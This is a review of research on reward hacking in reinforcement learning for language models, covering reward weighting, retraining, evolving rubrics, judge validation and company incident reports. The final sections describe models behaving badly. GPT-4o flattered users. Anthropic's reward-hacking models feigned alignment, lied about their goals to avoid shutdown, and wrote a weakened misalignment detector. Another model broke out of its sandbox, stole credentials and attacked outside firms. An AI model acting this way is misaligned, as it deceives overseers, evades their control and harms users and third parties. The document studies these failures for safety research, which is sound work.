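When a reward has several components, fixed weights can cause reward hacking even if every component measures what it should. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with equal weights for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the accuracy component fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model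 had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three points. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% afterwards.

Adaptive schemes change the weights during training. The simplest, from He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, calculates each component's coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of its scores in the current batch divided by their mean. The weight of component k is

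weight_k = CV_k / (sum of the CVs of all components)

The rule gives little weight to a reward component if nearly all answers get the same score on it, because that score can't help tell good answers from bad ones. In an experiment on calling software tools, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps. The rule then moved weight to the reward for correct format, and the model learned the format sooner than it did under equal weights.

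Yuan and colleagues use three signals in their scheme, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection. A component gains weight if its average score is lower than the others', if its scores vary widely, or if it has stopped improving. The scheme multiplies the three signals, so a component gains the most weight when all three conditions hold.

In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use gradients to adjust the weight of each reward component. A component's gradient is the change to the policy's parameters that would raise that component's score fastest. The component gains weight if its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the sum of all the gradients. In their mathematics experiment, the weight for conciseness quickly fell from a third to about a fifth, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

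| Scheme | What raises a component's weight | Result compared with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Scores that vary widely relative to their mean | Tool-calling accuracy of 33.5% instead of 32.6% (1.5B model) and 36.4% instead of 36.3% (3B) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Low, unstable or stalled scores | Mathematics accuracy of 60.7% instead of 37.5%, but a format score of 70 instead of 94 |
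| Lu and colleagues | A large gradient that agrees with the others | Mathematics accuracy of 83.6% instead of 83.0%, with answers of 650 tokens instead of 861 |

The large gain in Yuan and colleagues' experiment is partly due to a weak baseline, which weighted accuracy, format and length equally. Under equal weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length rules beats a correct answer that breaks both. Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. This raised accuracy to 45.9%, but the two answers still tie. Developers could give accuracy more than half of the total weight, so that any correct answer beats any wrong one. When the components were closely related, as with helpfulness, correctness and coherence in chat, the adaptive scheme raised the average score by less than one point out of 100.

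He et al. found that their rule lengthened a training step by less than 3%, while a gradient-based scheme lengthened it by 159 to 189% and usually did no better.

These schemes respond mainly to how training is progressing, not to evidence that a component has stopped measuring the goal. Suppose a flawed component gives one point to answers that praise themselves and none to others, while a sound component has a CV of 0.5. When 5% of answers contain self-praise, the flawed component's CV is about 4.4, and He and colleagues' rule gives it 90% of the weight. When 95% contain it, the CV is about 0.23 and the weight falls to 31%. The rule would therefore encourage self-praise while it was rare, and would give the flawed component less weight than the sound one only after most answers contained it.

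The other schemes have similar weaknesses. Yuan and colleagues' scheme treats a low score on a flawed component as a shortfall, and they acknowledge that the scheme "does not validate the rewards themselves". In the gradient-based scheme, two components with the same bias would strengthen the signal for raising each other's weights. If their gradients were identical and a sound third component had an equally large gradient at right angles to theirs, the signal for each biased component would be twice as strong as the signal for the sound one.

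Lu and colleagues also tested a method that evaluates the policy on separate validation problems and increases all rewards when its results on them improve. This is closer to a held-out check, but the method scores those problems with the same rewards, so an exploit would still count as progress. To respond to a failing reward component, developers would have to base its weight on something outside the reward, such as its agreement with recent human judgements.

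### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Correcting one bias can shift the reward model or the policy towards another, a problem called bias substitution. The correction can therefore make matters worse even when developers have identified the original bias correctly. Bias substitution is most likely when the two biases are correlated, as with length and formatting, because long answers tend to have more headings and lists.

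Suppose a simple reward model adds 0.5 points per unit of length and 0.2 per unit of formatting. Both features have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. If developers remove length from the model and refit it to the same human ratings by least squares, the weight on formatting rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, because formatting now predicts much of what length used to predict. The refitted model no longer rewards length directly, but a policy can still raise its score by adding headings and lists.

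The policy can also switch to another exploit when the rest of the reward stays the same. In this invented example, the reward model overrates both padded answers and confident wrong answers. The last two columns give the shares after training with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, before and after the developers lower the padded answers' proxy score to its true value of 0.2.

| Answer type | True reward | Proxy score | Share at the start | Share with both errors | Share after the correction |
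|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 0.70 | 90% | 19% | 47% |
| Padded | 0.2 | 0.90 | 5% | 59% | 0% |
| Confident but wrong | −1.0 | 0.85 | 5% | 22% | 53% |

The correction makes the proxy more accurate and more than doubles the share of careful answers. But it also more than doubles the share of confidently wrong answers, which do more harm than padding, so the average true reward falls from 0.10 to −0.05. A developer who checked only for padding would consider the correction a complete success.

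Something similar happened in the simulations described earlier, where researchers closed one loophole after another and the model's exploits kept changing. Even when the components are sound, shifting the weights between them can improve one result and worsen another. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama model to answer questions with citations, switching from equal weights to a rival scheme that favours fast-improving components raised the correctness score on one benchmark from 14.8 to 21.3 but lowered the citation score from 71.7 to 33.3. OpenAI's 2025 change to the mix of rewards for GPT-4o is an example from a deployed system.

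This risk doesn't justify leaving a known bias in place. If the confidently wrong answers in the example had a true reward of 0.1 instead of −1.0, the same correction would raise the average from 0.33 to 0.53. Whether a correction helps depends on what replaces the exploit, so developers need held-out measures of several qualities, including ones the correction wasn't meant to affect. A short trial run with the new weights would reveal a substitution that can't be found by rescoring old answers, because the substitute behavior may be rare until the policy trains on the corrected reward.

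### Worst-case weights for correlated proxies

These corrections assume that developers can tell which answers or components to trust. In their work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues assume only that developers know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Many possible true rewards fit that correlation, so their method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.

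This seems to require a search through infinitely many rewards, but they derive a formula for the worst case. Let r be the correlation, and let P be the policy's gain in average proxy score over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations. The guaranteed gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

As before, χ² measures the policy's movement. P² measures the part of that movement that is towards outputs with higher proxy scores, and the correlation gives some assurance about this part. It gives no information about the remainder, χ² − P², so the formula counts all of the remainder as harmful.

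Subtracting P² gives a tighter guarantee than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. For the heavily trained policy in the three-answer example, their formula puts the largest possible fall in true reward at 0.32. The new formula puts it at 0.255, which equals the actual fall.

The match is exact because only two sets of true rewards in this example have the right mean, spread and correlation. The actual set gives 1.0 for careful answers, 0.5 for brief ones and 0.2 for padded ones. The other gives 0.69 for careful answers, 0.61 for brief ones and 1.88 for padded ones. If a developer can't tell which set is right, the policy with the best worst-case average true reward gives 84% careful and 16% padded answers. Its average is 0.875 under either set. Training with a KL penalty in the same example never gets above about 0.77.

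Because a language model can give so many different answers, far more rewards fit a given correlation with the proxy, and the worst of them can be much worse than the real one. Guarding against all of them may leave little room for improvement. Assuming a lower correlation protects developers against a less accurate proxy, but gives up more of the improvement an accurate one could bring. As with the earlier guarantee, developers need trusted scores to choose which correlation to assume, and new tasks or changed preferences can make an old estimate wrong.

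Liu and colleagues report that in five test environments their policies had better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' χ² penalty. They also report that average rewards were higher and varied less over a wide range of correlations between proxy and goal. This second result is more informative because the method optimises worst-case reward.

They also describe a version for cases in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as average speed and commuting time in traffic control. The worst case is then a set of weights on those features. Developers can use these weights to see which features would do the most damage if the proxy weighted them wrongly, and check those features first.

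## Experiments on replacing or repairing the proxy

Once the policy gives answers unlike those in the original data, developers need new judgements of those answers, because reweighting old labels can't supply them. Developers can use the new judgements to train a new proxy or correct the one they have.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Iterated RLHF repeats the RLHF process several times. In each round, people compare answers from the latest policy, and developers train a new reward model on the comparisons and then train the policy against it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback. Their policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced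 human annotators and labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions per round. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

The researchers compared three ways of using labels from earlier rounds. Pooling all of them gave the highest gold scores. Drawing a fixed-size sample from all rounds gave lower scores, and using only the newest labels gave slightly lower scores still. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive with all three methods.

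Fresh labels therefore helped even when their number stayed the same, as expected from the inconsistency proof by Ackermann and colleagues. Pooling probably helped further mostly by providing more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward models had 4,000 training comparisons and the others had 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that their proxies were barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so developers with much more data per round might gain less from pooling.

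Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their parameters. With the small reward models, none of these methods did much better than using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest did nearly as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round, but both methods require running every earlier reward model during training.

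Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth under every design. More rounds might not remove it. A reward model is stable if training a policy on it, and then retraining the reward model on that policy's answers, gives the same reward model. The known proof that repeated retraining leads to a stable reward model assumes that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that this is generally untrue of reinforcement learning.

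### Restarting or continuing the policy

Replacing the reward model doesn't undo what the policy learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round from the original policy, from the latest policy, and from a weighted average of the parameters of the previous round's starting and final policies.

Restarting the policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued without a restart became overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Runs that used labels in the same way but restarted the policy improved every time. With parameter averaging, runs improved steadily on average, but the most overoptimised ones didn't recover.

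Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure of continued training to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. If a policy gives padded answers 99% of the time, all eight answers in a group are padded in 92% of cases. Even a perfect reward then gives all eight the same score, so the policy learns nothing from them. At 65% padded answers, this happens in only 3% of cases. A policy is therefore much easier to correct before an exploit has replaced most of the alternatives.

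The KL penalty can also preserve an exploit if developers use the wrong reference policy. Suppose they replace the faulty scores in the three-answer example with the true rewards and train at β = 0.5. The best policy under the new objective gives about 2% padded answers if the reference is the original policy, but 29% if it is the heavily trained policy.

Restarting throws away the useful part of earlier training along with the exploit. Developers could instead return to a copy of the policy from just before the gold score began to fall. Wolf and colleagues didn't test this, although they recommend stopping each round early if the next round will build on the resulting policy.

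### Learning a correction to the proxy

A proxy may be wrong about only a few kinds of behaviour, in which case learning a new reward from nothing wastes what the old one gets right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn a correction g to add to it:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older controller. The method then refits g to all the preferences collected so far and repeats the process with the repaired reward. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, because it mainly provides a contrast with behaviour that exploits the proxy.

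A preference between two answers doesn't show which of their scores was wrong. Suppose the proxy scores a padded answer 0.9, a careful one 0.7 and a brief one 0.4. People prefer the brief answer to the padded one, and the correction has to put it 0.2 points ahead. Splitting the change equally raises the brief answer to 0.75 and lowers the padded one to 0.55, which also puts the brief answer above the careful one. Lowering only the padded answer, to 0.2, leaves the careful answer with the highest score.

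To favour this kind of correction, the method minimises

(error in predicting preferences) + λ₁ · G_right + λ₂ · G_wrong

G_right is the sum of g² over both behaviours in a pair, averaged over the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. Penalising it protects scores that seem sound. G_wrong is the average of g² for the preferred behaviour in each pair that the proxy ranked wrongly, so penalising it pushes the method to lower the rejected behaviour's score instead. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink from round to round, which lets later preferences override the assumption that the proxy mostly errs by scoring behaviours too high.

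Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. They generated the preferences from the true reward and ran each experiment three times. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference in all four environments. By the end, they also matched or beat every alternative, including a reward learned from preferences alone. Without the two penalties, training was much less stable, because the corrections overvalued the reference policy's mediocre actions.

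The repaired reward did not always remain reliable under longer training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on the finished reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. This was probably because the preferences covered only behaviour that the policies had reached during the repair, and with further training the policies reached new behaviour that the reward scored wrongly. Developers should therefore test a repaired reward for at least as long as they intend to train on it.

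### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed rubric can become useless even if every criterion is sound. Once nearly all answers meet the criteria, they get nearly equal scores, and the policy has little to learn from. Several recent methods address this by revising the rubric, or the whole reward, during training.

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, update a rubric generator at every training step. The generator and the policy share one underlying model but have separate sets of trainable parameters. The policy writes several answers to a question, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

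- how widely it spreads the answers' scores
- how much its criteria differ from one another
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric written in advance
- how much the answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the policy uses the new rubric to revise them

RACE, from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, revises its rubrics only when scores stop separating answers. A single Qwen model with 8 billion parameters writes both the answers and the rubrics, and a smaller judge, which never changes, does the scoring. The procedure is as follows:

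1. For each of 64 prompts, write one rubric and eight answers, and have the judge score the answers with the rubric.
2. If the scores for a prompt are nearly equal (a standard deviation of at most 0.03, or at least 70% of pairs tied), keep its answers out of the policy update. Train the policy on the rest.
3. Check whether the answers with nearly equal scores are also alike in wording and meaning. If they are, discard them. If they differ, the rubric is probably at fault, so store the highest- and lowest-scoring answers along with the gap between their scores.
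4. Count the prompts whose scores are both high and close together (a standard deviation of at most 0.06). When their share, smoothed over recent steps, reaches 40%, pause the policy's training and start training the rubric writer. Otherwise return to step 1.
5. Draw 64 stored pairs, write eight new rubrics for each, and have the judge score both answers with every rubric. Reward each rubric with the new gap divided by the old one, limited to between −1 and 1. Count an old gap smaller than 0.05 as 0.05.
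6. Repeat step 5 until the average rubric reward over the last five steps is no more than 0.005 above the average over the five steps before. Then return to step 1.

These thresholds are starting values. The program adjusts them during training so that about 20% of prompts are left out of the policy updates, policy phases last about 25 steps, and rubric phases last about 12.

Sometimes the criteria are adequate but the reward combines them badly. For example, a criterion against made-up statistics may barely lower the total score of an otherwise polished answer, whereas a separate penalty would lower it more. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows changes to the criteria, the scoring method and the rule for combining scores. Every five steps, an AI designer examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault in the reward, and proposes several changes. The current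 and proposed rewards then score the same recent answers. A proposal replaces the current reward only if it corrects the fault while preserving sound scores and useful differences between answers.

*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a record of past answers, diagnoses and rubric changes. Its written instructions define three kinds of update. A defensive update closes off an exploit or other unwanted behavior, a curriculum update raises the standard when answers meet the current criteria too easily, and a maintenance update keeps a working rubric stable. A language model reads the latest results and relevant records, judges which of these written conditions apply, and chooses an update.

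All four studies report gains over fixed rewards, though the evidence varies in strength. Policies trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, most of which have answer keys. When Chen and colleagues changed only the switching rule, so that phases switched every 50 steps regardless of the scores, the average was 71.3. With EvoRubrics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 36.6% of the points on difficult health questions, compared with 27.8% after training on the fixed reference rubrics and 22.5% for the base model. But Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the same judge scored the answers in training and in the final test.

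EvoRS had its largest effect on role-play, where three judges not used in training gave its policy an average score of 65.7, compared with 60.9 for the base model. None of the four competing methods improved on the base model. When Li and colleagues allowed only the criteria to change, the score was 61.2, which suggests that changing the scoring and combining rules mattered.

### Using the final reward from the start

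If a changing reward works better only because it ends up as a better reward, developers could find that reward in a trial run, freeze it, and use it throughout the real run. Li and colleagues tested this, as did Wu and colleagues. Higher scores in the table are better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and test | Initial reward throughout | Final reward throughout | Changing reward |
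|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, science | 38.9 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, medicine | 33.7 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, writing | 57.1 | 59.9 | 60.3 |
| Li and colleagues, writing | 56.3 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Li and colleagues, role-play | 59.9 | 60.6 | 65.7 |

The AMARIS experiments covered seven benchmarks, including four that are not in the table. Across the seven, the frozen final rubric produced 70% to 100% of the gain from a changing rubric. On six of them, the difference between the two was smaller than the standard deviation Wu and colleagues found across repeated evaluations of the same trained model. In the EvoRS experiments, the frozen final reward produced only 4% of the gain from a changing reward on writing and 12% on role-play.

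The AMARIS changes may have added criteria that are useful at any stage, while the EvoRS changes may have fitted the reward to faults that appear only late in training. Neither study tested this explanation. A frozen reward is still worth trying, because developers can examine it thoroughly before the run and its scores keep the same meaning throughout.

All four methods also keep training the same policy after each change, and none of the studies compared this with a restart. In the EvoRS writing experiment, the share of answers with known hacking patterns fell further after a change to the reward and ended at 6.5%, compared with 7.7% for the base model and 10.1 to 14.7% for the competing methods. Continuing can therefore work in some cases. It may have worked here because EvoRS reviews the reward every five steps, whereas Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round. But more frequent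 changes aren't always better. When Chen and colleagues aimed for phases less than half as long, the average benchmark score fell from 73.0 to 71.4.

### Comparing scores across a change

After developers change the proxy, a rise or fall in average reward no longer shows whether the policy has improved. In the three-answer example, heavy training raises the average proxy score to 0.815. If the developers then switch to a new proxy that gives every answer its true reward, the average drops to 0.455, although the policy hasn't changed. This drop doesn't measure the harm done by training. To measure that, the developers also have to score the original policy's answers with the new proxy, which gives an average of 0.71.

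As with an updated judge, scoring the same answers with the old and new proxies shows how much of the change in scores comes from the difference in scale. EvoRS does this with recent answers before every switch. Developers who want a continuous record also need to keep answers from earlier stages and rescore them after each switch.

To compare reward models with the gold model, Wolf and colleagues rescaled each set of scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Rescaling removes differences that don't affect which policy is best, but it also removes any change in the average, so developers can't measure progress with scores rescaled separately at each stage. Even after rescaling, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart late in every round.

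The reward curve is especially hard to interpret when the rubrics keep changing. Throughout RACE training, all eight answers scored at least 0.8 on about 75% of prompts. This could have happened because the answers and the standards both rose, or because neither did. Only tests outside the reward could show which, and the final benchmark results suggest that the answers did improve.

Triggers based on the old proxy's scores also need checking after a switch. In the three-answer example, a rule to stop when the average score falls below 0.6 would have halted the run as soon as the more accurate proxy replaced the old one.

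### Errors that a replacement inherits

A new proxy can repeat the old one's errors if developers use the old scores to train it. RACE rewards new rubrics for keeping the old order of each stored pair. Suppose an old rubric wrongly gives a padded answer 0.9 and seven careful answers 0.7 each. Because 75% of the pairs among these eight answers are tied, RACE stores the padded answer as the better one and a careful answer as the worse, with a gap of 0.2. RACE would then give the highest reward to a new rubric that repeated the mistake with the same gap, and the lowest, −1, to one that reversed the order by giving both answers their true rewards.

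If all eight scores are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, so the rubric writer may train on an arbitrary order. Chen and colleagues report that gaps smaller than 0.025 made up about 5% of the cases they analysed. Benchmark results improved overall despite these problems, but a rubric's ability to separate answers is no evidence that it ranks them correctly.

The rubric and policy may also drift together when the reward depends on nothing outside them. Ding and colleagues tested a version of EvoRubrics without reference rubrics, in which a new rubric earned credit when answers revised with its help scored higher on that same rubric. This version scored 34.0% on the health questions, close to the full method's 36.6%, but did worse than the base model on two other tests. On a second medical benchmark, it earned 41.7% of the available points, compared with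 56.0% for the base model and 60.5% for the full method. On the other test, it completely followed 34.5% of instructions, compared with 47.8% for the base model and 53.9% for the full method.

The missing reference rubrics don't fully explain the decline. Part of it came before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate a larger model's answers. Training on the fixed reference rubrics also led to similar losses. The full method avoided those losses by combining a changing rubric with an outside standard. Ding and colleagues still warn that a policy and an evaluator built on the same model may strengthen each other's biases.

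Collecting fresh labels doesn't correct a reward model's bias if the source of the labels shares it. If annotators like padding, each new reward model will learn to score padding highly, and the process can settle on a stable but wrong reward. Wolf and colleagues couldn't have detected such an error in their experiments, because they used the same gold model to provide the labels and measure the results.

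### Validating a new judge

A judge that does well on stored answers can still be a poor training reward, as with the story judges that Raychev and colleagues tested. Chen and colleagues compared RACE with Skywork, a fixed reward model. On RewardBench2, which tests how well reward models pick the best answer, Skywork scored 86.4 and RACE's rubrics scored 49.2. Yet the policy trained against Skywork averaged 63.5 on the eight benchmarks, almost ten points below the policy trained with RACE.

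*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller procedure and tries it on Jev, a commercial judge that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. Jev's verdict stands when it is confident, and a stronger judge can review the uncertain cases. The main danger is therefore a harmful answer that Jev confidently passes as safe, because it gets no second review.

Before training, developers fix the wording of the judge's question and the confidence level at which a verdict counts as certain. Lee and colleagues choose the lowest level at which at least 95% of the certain verdicts on 100 human-labelled answers are correct. For Jev, this level was 0.93.

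Next, developers compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a larger stored set to find out what kinds of errors it makes. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers but never confidently flagged a harmless one. Developers also try to fool the judge, for example by adding a sentence that claims the answer is safe, and check how often it agrees with the judge it would replace.

The third stage is a trial training run. Two outside judges, which play no part in the reward, look for harmful answers that the new judge confidently approves. Developers compare the rate of these answers in the first 50 steps with the rate in steps 150 to 299. The new judge passes the trial if the 95% confidence interval for the change is entirely below zero and fails if it is entirely above. If the interval includes zero, or if the second outside judge finds a significant increase, people have to examine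 answers from the end of the run.

The trial run revealed a problem that could not have been found from the stored answers. When the reward was the probability that an answer was safe, confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs according to the main outside judge, and the decrease was statistically significant in seven. Lee and colleagues then kept the same judge for the reward but rounded its probability to 0 or 1, and confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A separate benchmark would not have revealed this increase, because the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers fell from 28.7% for the original model to about 16.5%.

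Using two outside judges was useful when Lee and colleagues trained on WildGuard, an open safety classifier, instead of Jev. Confidently passed harm showed no clear change under the main outside judge, but it rose in both runs under the other. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers to harmful prompts. Many of these answers began with a refusal and then gave the harmful information.

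In the last stage, two people labelled 200 answers from the end of training. By their labels, the outside judges had greatly overestimated the problem. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed but the main outside judge had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% were harmful by the final human label. However, the two annotators often disagreed. Ten of the answers that Jev had confidently passed were harmful by the final label, and two stronger AI models caught only one of them. Adding more AI judges may therefore do little to find the errors they share.

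A completely new judge has to go through all four stages. For a new version of the same judge, Lee and colleagues repeat the comparison with human labels, keep the old confidence level if it still meets the 95% rule, and carry out new trial runs. Choosing a new level for a new version of Jev would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two answers among the 100.

The two versions of Jev agreed on 98.2 to 99.3% of answers, depending on the dataset. Rescoring all 4,324 answers cost 14 cents. High agreement shows only that little changed between versions, and the new version still passed 29 of the 267 harmful answers with high confidence.

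Lee and colleagues set only the rule for the confidence level before their experiments and developed the other criteria from the results, so the full procedure still needs testing on other judges. A team could adopt the procedure as it stands and set all the criteria in advance, including who may approve the switch.

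## What AI companies have reported from their own training runs

In most of the experiments above, researchers either planted the flaw in the proxy or had a gold score that revealed it. A company training a commercial model usually has no gold score and doesn't know the flaw in advance. It trains on many rewards at once and may learn of a failure only from its users. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of such failures.

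### User feedback and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

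The other changes involved fresher training data and the model's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but separate tests can miss a fault that appears only in combination. To use invented figures, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that lead by 0.15 points. The honest answer still leads by 0.15 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.15 points after all three.

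Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on stored datasets, had its own experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated test results were generally good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the experts said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

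The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and so shared the bias of the signal that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers have become worse. The experts' impressions were closer to a held-out measure because they were not used in the reward.

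By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem from early usage and user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether it later removed the thumbs signal from training or gave it less weight.

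OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company has since promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good, but it did not publish a score at which it would do so.

### Creature metaphors from a personality reward

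A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a slower and mostly harmless failure. OpenAI had trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the playful style of ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, but the reward also tended to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to check for them too. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This was the first warning, but the company didn't consider it especially alarming.

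OpenAI investigated again after a larger increase with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from training that contained creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half.

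OpenAI doesn't report how large the advantage was, but even a small one can have a strong effect. An extra 0.1 points of reward makes an answer about seven times as likely as an otherwise identical one, according to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.05.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred to answers given without the prompt. Later training could strengthen the habit, because the company reuses some of its models' answers as examples for models to imitate. Investigators found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

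In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress the words.

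This case complicates the advice to restart the policy after replacing a proxy. Restarting worked well in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but a new model can learn the old behavior if developers train it to imitate the old model's answers. Developers who remove a faulty reward therefore also have to find the training data it influenced.

OpenAI does not describe a rule for how large a rise in creature words would prompt action. The 175% increase was easy to measure, but OpenAI did not retire the personality until about four months after that measurement.

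### Reward hacking in Anthropic's coding environments

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports on a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers deliberately let a proxy fail to find out what else a model learns when training rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, each consisting of tasks, the software the model uses to do them, and a procedure that computes the reward.

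The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and pretend to be aligned, although nobody had trained it to deceive. In one example, a user asked about its goals, and the model reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would lead to its shutdown. It then made up a harmless answer about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

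According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), ordinary RLHF removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Developers who tested the model only in conversation would have thought they had solved the problem.

The most successful remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers leave the reward unchanged but change the training prompt to present reward hacking as allowed. This greatly reduced the other misaligned behaviour, while prompts that strictly warned against hacking made it worse. A possible explanation is that rewarding a hack the prompt forbids also rewards disobedience. If the prompt permits hacking, the same hack is consistent with following instructions, so the model may be less likely to associate it with deception or sabotage.

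Two experiments that used imitation instead of reinforcement learning fit this explanation. In a separate study, Anthropic trained a model on examples of hacked tests, with prompts that asked for hacks, and the model did not learn to hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* trained GPT-4o to imitate honest answers that had been generated with an instruction encouraging hacking. The instruction was removed for training, and GPT-4o hacked more afterward. The prompt paired with an answer seems to partly determine what a model learns from it.

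Inoculation prompting doesn't repair the proxy, so the policy can still earn rewards by cheating instead of learning the task. Rogero adds that nobody understands well why it works, that later research has found gaps in it, and that the study recommends it only as one of several defences. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses it when training Claude, as a backstop against undetected hacks. Developers have to adopt it in advance for that purpose, because they can't respond to a hack they haven't detected.

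The 2025 study gave the model hints, so it did not show what happens when a model finds the hacks itself. Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's environments that the company knew were hackable (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its isolated test system, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key. The version of the model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

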